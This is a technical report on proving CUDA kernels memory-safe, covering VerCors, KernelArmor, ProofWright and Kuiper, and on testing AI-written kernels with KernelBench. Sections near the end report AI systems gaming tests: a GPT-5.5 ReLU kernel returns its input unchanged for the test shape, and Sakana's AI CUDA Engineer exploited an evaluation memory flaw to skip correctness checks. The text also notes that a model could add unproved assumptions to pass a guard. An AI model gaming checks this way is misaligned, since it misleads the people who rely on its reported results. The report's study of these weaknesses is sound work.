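Suppose the host code allocates an *n* × *n* matrix and computes the element count in 32 bits. For *n* = 65,537, the correct count is 4,295,098,369, but the wrapped result is typically 131,073. The program would allocate about 0.003% of the memory it needs. The solver's equations would still use 4,295,098,369 as the size, so every access would appear to be in bounds.

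Singh and colleagues found overflows of this kind in the host code of six benchmark programs, including `lud` and a matrix multiplication. Malformed inputs made the allocation sizes wrap to huge numbers, and the programs crashed when they requested the memory.

Static tools can check for overflow. ESBMC, the verifier behind ESBMC-GPU, lists arithmetic overflow among the errors it detects, alongside array bounds.

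### Accesses before the start of a buffer

SCuBA's out-of-bounds condition tests whether the index is too large, but not whether it is negative. In a kernel where each thread averages its own element with the one to its left, the first thread reads index −1, which is before the start of the array. This index is never greater than or equal to the size, so the solver finds no solution and the access passes the check.

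The published condition omits index < 0, which would be simple to add and may already be in the implementation. The omission matters because filters and convolutions often read neighbouring elements. Both gaps affect PyTorch's adaptive average pooling, where a column wraps to −32. The solver's equations would give 32, and even the correct value of −32 would not meet the published condition.

### Code without source and buffers without a `cudaMalloc`

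SCuBA needs the source code of both the kernel and the program that launches it, so it cannot analyse the kernels inside cuBLAS or cuDNN.

Machine-learning frameworks are also hard to analyze, even when all their source code is public. SCuBA gets the size of a global array from the `cudaMalloc` call that creates it. In PyTorch, that call usually allocates a large block for a memory pool, and Python code sets each tensor's size at run time. An analysis that looked only for `cudaMalloc` would find either no size for the tensor or the size of the whole pool allocation.

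An analysis of a PyTorch kernel therefore has to get the relation between each tensor's size and the kernel's other arguments from somewhere else. A developer can write this relation as the kernel's contract, and the solver can then use it in place of the equation that SCuBA would take from the host code.

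## Can heavily optimised kernels be proved safe?

Some heavily optimised kernels can be proved safe. KernelArmor, a tool from NVIDIA and Stanford University, has done this for attention and normalisation kernels written for speed. But in its main tests it produced a proof for only 84 of 740 programs. It reported a potential bug in 582, mostly integer overflow or memory accesses at unsuitable addresses. Each of its proofs also depends on a contract that a language model writes.

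### Contracts and permissions

KernelArmor uses VerCors, a deductive verifier from the University of Twente. VerCors takes a program and its contract, derives a list of statements that must be true, called proof obligations, and tries to prove each one. The developer writes the contract in specially marked comments, which ordinary compilers ignore. According to the VerCors tutorial, the tool translates the annotated program for Viper, a verification framework that uses the solver Z3.

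The University of Twente's *Specification and Verification of GPGPU Programs* (2013) begins with a kernel in which each thread writes its own number into the array element at that index. The code gives neither the array's length nor the number of threads, so nobody can tell from the code alone whether the writes stay in bounds. The kernel's contract specifies both and requires them to be equal. With *n* threads and *n* elements, both are numbered from 0 to *n* − 1, so every write stays in bounds.

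The contract also assigns permissions. A permission is a number between 0 and 1 that a thread holds for one array element. Writing requires a permission of 1, and reading requires any permission above 0. Across all threads, the permissions for an element never add up to more than 1, so no thread can write to an element while another can access it. Permissions exist only for elements inside the array, so if threads have permission for every access, the kernel has no data races or out-of-bounds accesses.

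In the guarded adding kernel, every thread needs a fraction of the permission for the first *n* elements of A and B. Each thread whose index is below *n* also needs full permission for its own element of C. VerCors treats *n*, the block number and the thread number as unknowns. The guard ensures that the index is below *n* at the write to C, so the thread has the permission and the proof succeeds. The proof fails without the guard because a thread with index 1,000 has no permission for C[1,000] when *n* is 1,000.

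### Loops without a limit on iterations

In *ProofWright*, Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025) show how VerCors handles loops in a kernel that multiplies two *N* × *N* matrices. Each thread calculates a row and a column from its position in the grid and, if both are below *N*, computes that element of the result. To do so, it loops over *k* from 0 to *N* − 1, and each iteration reads element row × *N* + *k* of the first matrix.

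The annotation for the loop is the invariant 0 ≤ *k* ≤ *N*. VerCors has three things to prove:

1. The invariant holds before the first iteration, when *k* is 0.
2. If the invariant holds before an iteration, it also holds afterwards. The loop continues only while *k* is below *N*, so *k* + 1 is at most *N*.
3. The read is in bounds. Inside the loop, *k* and the row are both at most *N* − 1, so the index is at most (*N* − 1) × *N* + *N* − 1 = *N*² − 1, the last element.

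The proof covers any number of iterations, whereas ESBMC-GPU unrolls a loop only up to a limit.

The product row × *N* is often hard for solvers because both factors are unknown. The annotations therefore include a small helper function with its own contract. If the row and column are both below *N*, the helper's result is below *N*². VerCors proves this once and can then reuse it for each access.

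### A packed load from a one-element tensor

Optimised kernels often load several numbers with one instruction. The bias kernel described earlier does this with BF16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning. Each load fetches 16 bytes, or eight numbers, so load number *i* covers elements 8*i* to 8*i* + 7. The annotation that Chatterjee and colleagues give for this load is:

8 × *i* + 7 < length of the bias

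With a bias of 4,096 elements, the last load has *i* = 511 and reaches element 4,095, so the condition holds. With a bias of one element, the condition fails at the first load, because 7 is not less than 1.

The length in this condition is the length of the tensor view, so VerCors can reject the load even if the seven extra numbers lie in the same allocation, where runtime checkers accept them. But the length has to come from the contract or the host code.

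A developer could make the proof succeed without changing the kernel by adding a precondition that the bias has enough elements for every load. The proof would then cover only callers that meet this condition, and a caller that passes a one-element bias would still cause an out-of-bounds read. The developer could instead add a slower path that loads one number at a time for short tensors.

Packed loads must also be aligned, so the address of a 16-byte load must be a multiple of 16. If a BF16 view begins at the second element of a larger tensor, its address is two bytes off, and a 16-byte load from its start is misaligned even if all eight elements exist.

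### How KernelArmor builds a proof

Writing such annotations by hand takes expertise and time, which is the main reason few developers use deductive verification. KernelArmor automates the work in four steps:

1. A parser scans the program for features the tool does not support, and rewrites the rest in a form that VerCors accepts.
2. A language model, GPT-6 Astra in the experiments, reads the kernel and any available host code and writes the annotations. Its prompt includes a handbook of annotation patterns, which KernelArmor extends when a new pattern leads to a successful proof.
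3. A guard removes the annotations and checks that the remaining code matches the parser's output byte for byte. The model therefore cannot get a proof by quietly changing the kernel.
4. VerCors checks the annotated program. If a proof fails, the model receives the error message and revises its annotations, for up to 12 rounds in the main tests.

The result is "verified", "potential bug" or "inconclusive". For each potential bug, KernelArmor returns an input that should trigger it.

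Chatterjee and colleagues added about 20,600 lines of code to the VerCors verifier to handle many of the CUDA features that make optimised kernels fast and that earlier GPU verifiers did not support.

| CUDA feature | What it does | What the extended VerCors checks |
|---|---|---|
| Packed access | reads or writes several neighbouring elements at once | every element is in bounds and the address is aligned |
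| Pointer cast | treats the same memory as a different type | steps have the right size in bytes, for example 2 for BF16 and 16 for a group of eight |
| Dynamic shared memory | lets the host code set the size at launch | accesses fit the requested bytes, so 4*n* bytes hold *n* numbers of 4 bytes |
| Asynchronous copy (`cp.async`) | moves data from global to shared memory while the thread continues | no thread uses the data before the copy has finished |
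| Warp synchronisation | makes selected threads in a warp wait for one another | only those threads exchange permissions |
| Library calls and tensor-core operations | run ready-made code or special circuits for multiplying small matrices | the buffers meet a written contract for the operation |

It also handles inline PTX, templates and some atomic operations, which let threads update a shared value one at a time. KernelArmor detected every error in the cuCatch tests, but those tests are much simpler than the kernels in its main evaluation.

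### 740 programs

The main evaluation covered three suites, with 740 programs and 1,370 kernels in total. SOL-ExecBench contains kernels extracted from AI workloads. The second suite has 28 optimised kernel implementations that Chatterjee and colleagues describe as production-grade. The third, KernelBench, is a benchmark in which language models write CUDA versions of PyTorch operations.

| Suite | Programs | Kernels | Verified | Potential bug | Inconclusive |
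|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOL-ExecBench | 64 | 235 | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Optimised CUDA | 28 | 70 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| KernelBench | 648 | 1,065 | 48 | 540 | 60 |
| All | 740 | 1,370 | 84 | 582 | 74 |

The second suite gives the best evidence that optimised kernels can be proved safe. KernelArmor verified all nine attention and transformer programs, both convolutions and the one matrix multiplication. The three potential bugs were all in normalisation kernels. But 28 programs is a small sample, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose them.

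The results for other kernels were much worse. In KernelBench, KernelArmor reported a potential bug in all 54 pooling programs and in 92 of 112 activation programs, which apply a simple function to each number. In FlashInfer-Bench, the part of SOL-ExecBench with kernels for language-model inference, KernelArmor verified 2 of 16 programs and reported potential bugs in 10.

Based on percentages elsewhere in the paper, KernelArmor could not finish the proof in about 49 of the 74 inconclusive cases, and the other 25 or so involved unsupported features. Matrix multiplication accounts for three-quarters of the inconclusive KernelBench cases, partly because KernelArmor models only some library calls.

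The language model cost an average of $3.58 per program, or about $2,650 for all 740. Annotation and checking together took about 11 minutes for an average SOL-ExecBench program and 24 minutes for a KernelBench program. That is too slow to run after every small edit, but practical before a release.

### How many of the 582 are out-of-bounds accesses?

Few of them are plainly out-of-bounds accesses. Chatterjee and colleagues assigned each program with a potential bug to one main category. They counted 311 programs under integer overflow, 175 under misaligned access, and the remaining 96, about one in six, under null pointer accesses, invalid pointer calculations and data races. None of the published categories covers ordinary overruns, such as the one caused by the missing guard in the adding kernel, although some of the programs may contain them too.

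A misaligned access can lie entirely inside its array. Integer overflow is also a separate error, but it can cause an out-of-bounds access if the kernel uses the result to calculate an address. The paper's example is a max-pooling kernel that finds the start of one channel of one image with this expression:

`x + ((int64_t)(b * C + c)) * H * W`

Here `b` is the image's index in the batch, `C` the number of channels per image, `c` the current channel, and `H` and `W` the image's height and width. The programmer evidently expected large tensors, because the code uses `int64_t` to convert a number to 64 bits. But the computer calculates `b * C + c` in 32 bits before the conversion.

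KernelArmor reported the input `b` = 65,536, `C` = 32,768 and `c` = 0. The product is 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. It typically wraps around to −2,147,483,648 and stays negative when converted to 64 bits. For images of 2 × 2 pixels, the kernel would then start reading at an address about 34 GB before the start of the tensor. Converting `b` to 64 bits before the multiplication, as in `(int64_t)b * C + c`, fixes the bug.

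An overflow in an allocation size can also lead to out-of-bounds accesses, but an overflow in the number of blocks may only leave part of the output uncomputed. Chatterjee and colleagues found overflow in both index and grid calculations but did not publish how many of the 311 would lead to an out-of-bounds access.

### ProofWright and the same 100 kernels

ProofWright, the 2025 predecessor of KernelArmor, also had a language model write annotations for VerCors. Chatterjee and colleagues tested it on 100 kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for KernelBench's single-operator tasks. ProofWright verified 74, taking about three minutes each on average. They later ran KernelArmor on the same 100 kernels, and it verified 89.

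| Result on the 100 kernels | ProofWright | KernelArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 74 | 89 |
| Potential bug | no such category | 10 |
| Inconclusive | 24 | 1 |
| Unsupported | 2 | 0 |

In 17 of ProofWright's 26 failures, the annotations looked reasonable but the solver behaved erratically. In one matrix multiplication, an unrolled loop added four products per iteration. All the reads were in bounds, but VerCors could not prove it until the researchers removed the last two products. They eventually verified the complete kernel by adding an annotation that limited the facts the solver had to consider. Fast kernels often unroll loops and multiply unknown sizes together, so this problem gets worse with optimisation.

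In the other nine, the model did not find suitable annotations or VerCors lacked a feature. One of these kernels computes cross-entropy loss, a measure of a model's prediction error. Like the graph kernels that SCuBA flagged, it reads an index from another array, so a proof would need a precondition that every stored index is valid.

The improvement from 74 to 89 may not come from the new verifier alone, because KernelArmor also had patches around the solver and very likely a stronger language model. The ten potential bugs are all overflows, which ProofWright does not explicitly check for. Its guarantee covers memory accesses and data races, so it may have verified some of the kernels with these potential bugs. The KernelArmor paper does not report how many.

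These 100 kernels are also much simpler than those in the main evaluation. ProofWright supports none of the 1,370 kernels there.

### Writing the kernel and the proof together

KernelArmor and ProofWright start from finished CUDA code. *Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026) describes a language in which the programmer writes the kernel, its specification and its proof together. Kuiper is a library for F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Once the checker accepts the program, Kuiper translates it into ordinary CUDA.

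Kuiper prevents many indexing mistakes by taking the calculation away from the programmer. Suppose a 100 × 100 matrix is stored row by row and the kernel works on tiles of 10 × 10. To read row 2, column 3 of the tile at position (4, 5), a CUDA programmer has to calculate:

(10 × 4 + 2) × 100 + (10 × 5 + 3) = 4,253

In Kuiper, the programmer writes the row and column within the tile, and the library calculates the matrix index from them. The checker requires both numbers to be below 10. The library's developers had to prove that the index always stays within the matrix and that calculating it never overflows.

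Kuiper treats shared memory in a similar way. The programmer lists the arrays and their sizes, and Kuiper calculates the total number of bytes and where each array begins. This rules out the hand-calculated offsets that can make one array overlap another. For packed 16-byte copies, the checker requires the programmer to prove that both ends of the copy are in bounds and aligned.

The proofs are long. The table compares the number of lines the researchers wrote with the number of lines of CUDA that Kuiper generated.

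| Kernel | Lines in Kuiper | Lines of generated CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple matrix multiplication | 393 | 41 |
| Matrix multiplication in tiles | 1,636 | 107 |
| Matrix multiplication with tensor cores | 2,738 | 137 |
| Softmax | 224 | 68 |

Supporting libraries and the framework itself add about 23,000 lines, but the proofs also show that the kernels compute the right result, apart from rounding errors. One proof also covers many versions of a kernel. Martínez and colleagues generated 716 versions of the tensor-core multiplication, with different tile sizes and other settings, without needing a new proof for any of them. The fastest version ran nearly twice as fast as the median.

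The generated kernels were about as fast as handwritten CUDA for the same algorithm. The tensor-core version reached 87% of the speed of NVIDIA's cuBLAS on an RTX 3050, a consumer GPU, but only about 40% on an A100. Martínez and colleagues attribute much of the gap to features that Kuiper did not yet support, such as asynchronous copies. KernelArmor supports those copies, so it can check some kernels that Kuiper cannot yet express.

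The thesis *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026) criticises Kuiper for requiring a proof of the final, fully optimised program. It proposes OptiGPU, a system that aims for comparable guarantees with less proof work.

### What the proofs take for granted

VerCors checks most of what the language model writes. A wrong loop invariant or assertion makes the proof fail, which wastes time but does no other harm. However, VerCors assumes, without checking, that the preconditions hold whenever the kernel starts.

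A precondition can be too narrow. ProofWright's annotations often fix part of the launch, for example by requiring exactly 256 threads per block, and the proof then doesn't cover host code that launches 128. Preconditions can also contradict each other. If a contract requires *n* to be both below 1,000 and at least 1,000, no launch meets it, and VerCors can then prove any statement about the kernel. ProofWright's evaluation included basic checks for contracts that no launch could meet, but it did not confirm that the preconditions were the least restrictive possible.

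Chatterjee and colleagues tested the handbook by running KernelArmor on six kernels with and without it. KernelArmor verified a large matrix multiplication in seven rounds with the handbook, but reported a potential bug in the same source code after 13 rounds without it. The model may have generated different preconditions in the two runs, for instance by limiting the matrix size in one of them, in which case both results could be correct under their own contracts.

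The guard does not address this problem, because it checks only the code outside the annotations. VerCors also accepts annotations that state assumptions, which it treats as true without proof. A model could add an assumption that an index is in bounds and still pass the guard as the paper describes it. KernelArmor may have another check for this, and a simple search for such annotations would catch the obvious cases.

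An example in the ProofWright paper shows how a proof can succeed with a faulty contract. ProofWright can also check what a kernel computes, in this case ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can be calculated as (x + |x|) / 2. The kernel omits the brackets and calculates x + |x| / 2, which gives 3 instead of 2 when x is 2. The contract contains the same mistake, so the kernel satisfies it. This may be a slip in preparing the example, and it does not affect memory safety, but a wrong precondition about an array's length could go unnoticed in the same way.

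KernelArmor also assumes that library functions obey their contracts. It checks that a kernel passes large enough buffers to cuBLAS, for example, but not that cuBLAS stays inside them. GPU-Fuzz found a misaligned write in cuSPARSE, another NVIDIA library, which shows that such assumptions can fail.

The proofs also depend on how accurately the tools model the GPU. Martínez and colleagues based their model on the documentation and earlier research because CUDA has no official formal definition. Kuiper, for example, does not check CUDA's requirement that all threads in a warp take part in a tensor-core operation. KernelArmor's 20,600 added lines could contain mistakes that let an unsafe kernel pass.

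### Bugs that callers may never trigger

Many of the potential bugs depend on inputs that nobody may ever use. The overflow in the max-pooling kernel, for example, requires a batch of at least 65,537 images at 32,768 channels. Computer-vision models typically have at most a few thousand channels and process far smaller batches.

Similarly, the host code of the adding kernel adds 255 to the array length before dividing by 256. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum overflows only for lengths above 2,147,483,392. Three arrays of that length need nearly 26 GB, which fits on a data-centre GPU, but a programmer might reasonably decide that the kernel will never receive arrays that long.

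Developers still have reason to fix such bugs, because GPU memory keeps growing and a user who controls the tensor shapes could deliberately request an extreme one. The fix is often as simple as moving a 64-bit conversion. But the total of 582 potential bugs is a poor guide to how many programs would fail in normal use. Estimating that would require knowing the range of tensor shapes that each program's users request.

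Misaligned accesses may be easier to trigger, because a view can start in the middle of a tensor of any size. But they also depend on the caller, so a model that never passes such a view to the kernel will not trigger the error.

### Who has to check the contracts?

The maintainers of the host code are best placed to check a kernel's preconditions, because that code has the tensor shapes and sets the grid size. In PyTorch, they would usually be the developers of the operator that launches the kernel. VerCors can check a sample calling program against the kernel's contract, but not every Python program that might call the operator.

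The operator could test most preconditions against the actual values before each launch. For the bias kernel, it would check that the bias has at least as many elements as the packed loads need and that the address is a multiple of 16, and it would calculate the largest index in 64 bits. If a test fails, the operator can report an error or use a slower kernel that accepts the input. Conditions on the contents of an array, such as valid token IDs, take longer to check because the program has to examine every element.

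Someone also has to check that the contract permits the inputs users need. In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) describe how coding agents wrote verified Kuiper solutions to all 100 single-operator tasks in KernelBench. A person still reviewed every solution, partly because an agent might have written too weak a specification. Martínez and Sorensen argue that specifications are short and reusable enough for one review to cover many kernels. Reviewers also have to look for unproved steps. In this project, some technical proofs about which threads can access which data were still missing, and the checker had accepted placeholders for them.

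NVIDIA would have to do this check for cuBLAS and cuDNN. Outside researchers can test whether the libraries respect a contract, but they cannot prove it with VerCors without the source code.

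## What changes when AI systems write the kernels?

When a language model writes a kernel, there may be no programmer who knows which inputs the kernel can handle. Usually, the model proposes candidate versions, a test program compares their output with PyTorch's, and the fastest version that passes is kept. The tests normally use a single set of tensor shapes, so they provide little evidence about memory accesses at other shapes.

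Companies and research groups already use AI models to generate kernels. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) lists Stanford researchers, the start-ups Standard Kernel and mako, and NVIDIA, which has used the model DeepSeek-R1. Some of these groups add program analysis or a review by a second AI agent, but none provides formal guarantees. Meta has described KernelEvolve, a system that writes kernels for its various AI chips, and Google DeepMind has used its coding agent AlphaEvolve to speed up kernels for training its Gemini models.

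### Five random inputs of one shape

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test of this ability. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operators, 100 sequences of several operators and 50 complete models. In each task, the AI system receives PyTorch code and a function that generates the code's inputs, which fixes their shapes and number format. The system returns replacement code, usually containing CUDA kernels.

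KernelBench runs both versions on five random inputs and compares the outputs. If they agree within a tolerance, it compares the running times. The main score is the share of tasks for which a kernel is both correct and faster than PyTorch by a chosen factor. An out-of-bounds access counts against a kernel only if it crashes the program or visibly changes the output.

Models have become much better at passing this test. In February 2025, the best ones matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 produced a correct kernel for 99% of the single-operator tasks, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *KernelBench-Verified*).

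The shapes are fixed deliberately, because the fastest design depends on the size of the tensor. Zhang and colleagues made the test stricter by scaling and negating the input values, but they kept the shapes fixed and describe specialising for one shape as a legitimate optimisation. This is reasonable if the kernel never receives any other shape, which the host code can ensure by checking the shape before each launch. Specialising becomes dangerous when the host code accepts any tensor and somebody reuses the kernel in another program.

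### A guard that turned into a stray write

A kernel printed in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, shows what can go wrong. It multiplies each row of a matrix by one number. Each block handles 8 rows and 128 columns, so some positions in the blocks fall outside the matrix whenever its dimensions are not multiples of those sizes.

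An ordinary guard would make threads skip the surplus positions. Skipping can slow a kernel when threads in the same warp take different paths, so every thread in this kernel writes, and those at surplus positions write zero. These zeros go to out-of-bounds addresses, although according to a comment in the code, the kernel writes only if the position is in bounds.

Suppose the matrix has 1,001 rows and 128 columns. The host code launches enough blocks for 1,008 rows, and the seven extra rows write 7 × 128 = 896 zeros past the end of the output, or 3,584 bytes with 4-byte numbers. The output is correct, so comparing it with PyTorch's output reveals no error. PyTorch's memory pool adds no padding because the output takes up 512,512 bytes, an exact multiple of 512, so all the zeros overwrite whatever comes next in the pool.

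With 100 columns instead of 128, the result would be visibly wrong. The matrix is stored row by row, so column 100 of one row has the same address as column 0 of the next. The zeros could overwrite correct values in the first 28 elements of most rows.

The kernel passed KernelBench's test and ran 51 times as fast as PyTorch. Lange and colleagues include it because the PyTorch code does far more work than necessary, which inflates the speedup. They do not discuss the stray writes.

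### Flawed tasks and leftover answers

Lange and colleagues reviewed the 200 single-operator and operator-sequence tasks in KernelBench and listed 88 as compromised. In some, every output is so close to zero that the tolerance hides errors. In others, the output hardly depends on the input, or the PyTorch code is inefficient. Excluding these tasks reduced the average speedup of their own kernels from 3.13x to 1.49x.

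Models also exploit the test values. Zhang and colleagues describe a GPT-5.5 kernel for ReLU that returns its input unchanged when the input has the shape used in the test. ReLU changes only negative numbers, and KernelBench's random inputs contain none, so the kernel passes with a speedup of 374.

In the best-known case, Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for generating kernels, in February 2025 and reported very large speedups. The company soon acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

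PyTorch's memory pool could allow one such exploit. If the test program computes the correct answer first and then releases that tensor, the next tensor of the same size may receive the same memory, with the correct numbers still in it. A kernel that writes nothing would then pass the test and run extremely fast. A bounds check would not expose it, because it makes no out-of-bounds accesses.

In response, Lange and colleagues built the benchmark robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several shapes. This is an improvement, but the dimensions in its published example are almost all powers of two. A kernel for training a linear layer has to handle batches of 64 and 4, with 128 or 4,096 inputs and 10 or 4,096 outputs. Both input counts are multiples of eight, so a kernel that works only for such counts could still pass.

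### Language models as memory checkers

Lange and colleagues also used language models to predict whether a kernel was faulty before running it, with separate prompts for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numerical results. In each round, models proposed eight kernels, and only the four with the best predictions ran on a GPU.

The memory checker correctly classified 80% of 30 kernels; half were faulty, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers had tuned the prompt on these kernels, but accuracy was similar on about 20 others. Using all three checkers raised the share of valid kernels for forward-pass operators from 55–70% to 80–85%. Most of the gain came from filtering out kernels that did not compile.

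The published prompt for the memory checker describes a sensible procedure. The model has to work out the smallest and largest value of each index from the loops and guards, then compare them with the length of the array. But two of its instructions would undermine the result:

- The model should assume that every tensor starts at an address divisible by 16. This hides the misaligned accesses that a tensor view can cause, which KernelArmor later found in many programs.
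- The model should treat a host-side check as an error if the check could fail at run time. A kernel whose host code properly rejects unsuitable shapes would therefore look worse than one without any checks.

A better prompt could correct both, but the answer would still be an unproven prediction. The checker can save GPU time during a search, but it cannot replace a verifier for deciding whether to deploy the kernel.

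### A verifier inside the search

Chatterjee and colleagues tested the effect of including a verifier in the search. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 replaced a PyTorch operator with a CUDA kernel and tried to improve the kernel over eight rounds. They ran the agent seven times on each of 11 KernelBench tasks, for 77 runs, and then did the same with a second set-up.

In the first set-up, the fastest kernel with correct output won. In the second, KernelArmor also had to verify a kernel before it could become the new best. When a kernel failed, the agent received the reason and, for a potential bug, the line number. Its prompt also included an instruction to write kernels that are safe for every input the host code accepts.

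| Selection method | Runs with a verified kernel at the end |
|---|---|
| Fastest correct kernel wins | 12 of 77 |
| The same runs, with unverified kernels removed afterwards | 31 of 77 |
| KernelArmor checks each new best kernel during the run | 77 of 77 |

On average, the kernels from the second set-up were 0.99 times as fast as those from the first.

Of the 12 verified winners without KernelArmor, 11 were for the activation functions ReLU and GELU. None of the bugs in the other winners occurs at the benchmark's shapes. Many are integer overflows at sizes that few users will reach. Others occur in ordinary use, for example when a tensor view starts at an unsuitable address. Similarly, the layer-normalisation kernel mentioned earlier writes outside its shared memory at a batch size of 257. Its buffer may have room for only 256 entries, but the paper does not give the cause.

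Removing unverified kernels after the run worked poorly because the remaining kernels were often slow early attempts. For layer normalisation, the best remaining kernel was 1.74 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with 8.3 times when KernelArmor checked kernels during the run. For cumulative sums, the best remaining kernel was about six times slower than PyTorch.

When KernelArmor checked its kernels, the agent could repair a fast one instead of discarding it. In one run, KernelArmor rejected a kernel 6.4 times as fast as PyTorch because the kernel multiplied the batch size by the number of groups in 32 bits. With 16 groups, the product overflows at a batch size of 2²⁷, about 134 million. The next version kept the same design and passed. Other repairs added a slower path for misaligned views and a check that the input and output do not overlap.

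None of the repairs that Chatterjee and colleagues observed measurably changed the kernels' speed, which suggests that the agent did not usually leave out protection to make them faster. The kernels passed every test without protection, so the agent had no reason to add it.

### What the 0.99 includes

Two matrix-multiplication tasks, in which the verified kernels were 13% and 6% faster than the others, raised the average. Across the remaining nine tasks, the verified kernels were about 0.97 times as fast. The largest slowdown was in max pooling, where they were 0.89 times as fast.

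On those two tasks, the agent at first stopped using cuBLAS, apparently because nothing indicated that KernelArmor could check library calls, and its kernels were only 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast as PyTorch instead of 19 to 21 times. Chatterjee and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt to tell the agent that KernelArmor checks such calls against contracts, and the speedup rose to 21.5. This suggests that it helps to tell the agent what the checker can verify, but the 21.5 figure comes from a prompt that they adjusted after seeing the problem.

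Besides the verifier, the two set-ups differed in their prompts, only one of which asked for safe kernels. A third set-up, with that request but without KernelArmor, would have shown how many kernels become safe from the request alone. The proofs have the same limit as KernelArmor's other proofs, because a language model wrote the contracts.

The median KernelArmor check took 12 minutes, and half the runs spent more than 1.45 hours on checks. The most any run spent was 5.3 hours of its six-hour budget. In 13 runs, KernelArmor rejected a kernel that was more than 1% faster than the eventual winner. Four of those kernels had a potential bug. For the other nine, KernelArmor could not find a proof or did not support a library setting that the kernel used, so some of the rejected kernels may have been safe.

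### Safe kernels that compute the wrong thing

A kernel can stay inside its buffers and still return wrong numbers. For example, a kernel that fills its output with zeros is memory-safe, and so is the ReLU kernel that returns its input. In the KernelArmor experiment, only the comparison with PyTorch guarded against such kernels. The winning ReLU kernels were only 4% faster than PyTorch, so the agents evidently did not just return the input.

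*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) looked for wrong results and unsafe accesses together. Its tool, Dirigo, examined 6,988 programs that Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer had generated for KernelBench's operator-sequence tasks. All of them had passed KernelBench's test, but Dirigo found bugs in 600.

| Kind of bug | Programs | Also reported by Compute Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
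| Wrong result | 226 | 3 |
| Faulty synchronisation between threads | 220 | 220 |
| Faulty exchange of values within a warp | 73 | 14 |
| Out-of-bounds access to global memory, from a mismatched shape or layout | 56 | 56 |
| Out-of-bounds access to global memory, off by one | 11 | 1 |
| Read of uninitialised shared memory | 14 | 1 |
| All | 600 | 295 |

Dirigo records each program as it runs on the benchmark's shapes, so the 67 out-of-bounds accesses happen at those shapes. They occur in about 1% of the programs. Many of the programs are near-duplicates, and the 56 mismatches come from only six tasks. Compute Sanitizer probably missed ten of the 11 off-by-one errors because the next element lay in valid memory. Dirigo could not process 1,872 programs and ran out of time on 1,175, so there may be more bugs. The kernels date from early 2025, and newer models may make different mistakes.

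One of the wrong results shows how a test can miss a serious error. The program takes the smallest value across 16 channels, adds 64 of these minima and applies GELU. The kernel's loop stops one step early, so it adds only half of them. With KernelBench's random inputs, both the full sum and the half sum are strongly negative, so GELU returns almost exactly zero for both. The largest difference across 400,000 sampled outputs was 0.0005, within the tolerance of 0.01.

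Dirigo finds such errors by checking one element of the output for all inputs, whereas an ordinary test checks every element for a few inputs. It works backwards through both programs to get a formula for that element from each, and the solver Z3 looks for input values that make the formulas differ. A faulty kernel usually computes most of its output wrongly, so checking a few elements is enough. Of the 226 wrong results, 218 showed up at the first element.

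This is a form of equivalence checking, which aims to prove that two programs always give the same result. Volta, a tool by Driscoll and colleagues, does this for pairs of CUDA kernels. It runs the threads of a block with symbols in place of the tensor values and compares the resulting formulas. It proved several versions of FlashAttention, a fast attention kernel, equivalent to a simple one, and did the same for a model-written convolution 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. It also catches some out-of-bounds accesses. In one example, 64 threads read from a shared-memory array of 48 elements before reaching the bounds check. On three generations of GPU, the 16 extra threads received zeros and no error.

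Volta and Dirigo both require fixed tensor shapes and treat floating-point numbers as exact, so neither can show that a kernel is safe for other shapes or that its rounding errors are acceptable. Volta also checks only the first block of each kernel. In the unguarded adding kernel with 1,000 elements, every thread of the first block stays in bounds, so Volta would miss the overrun in the fourth block.

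Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) use the proof assistant Lean to prove that a kernel's 32-bit floating-point results match a reference, and VerCors to prove that the kernel is safe. *RESOLVE* (Gargary, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) combines testing with proof, and its method does not depend on the kernel's language.
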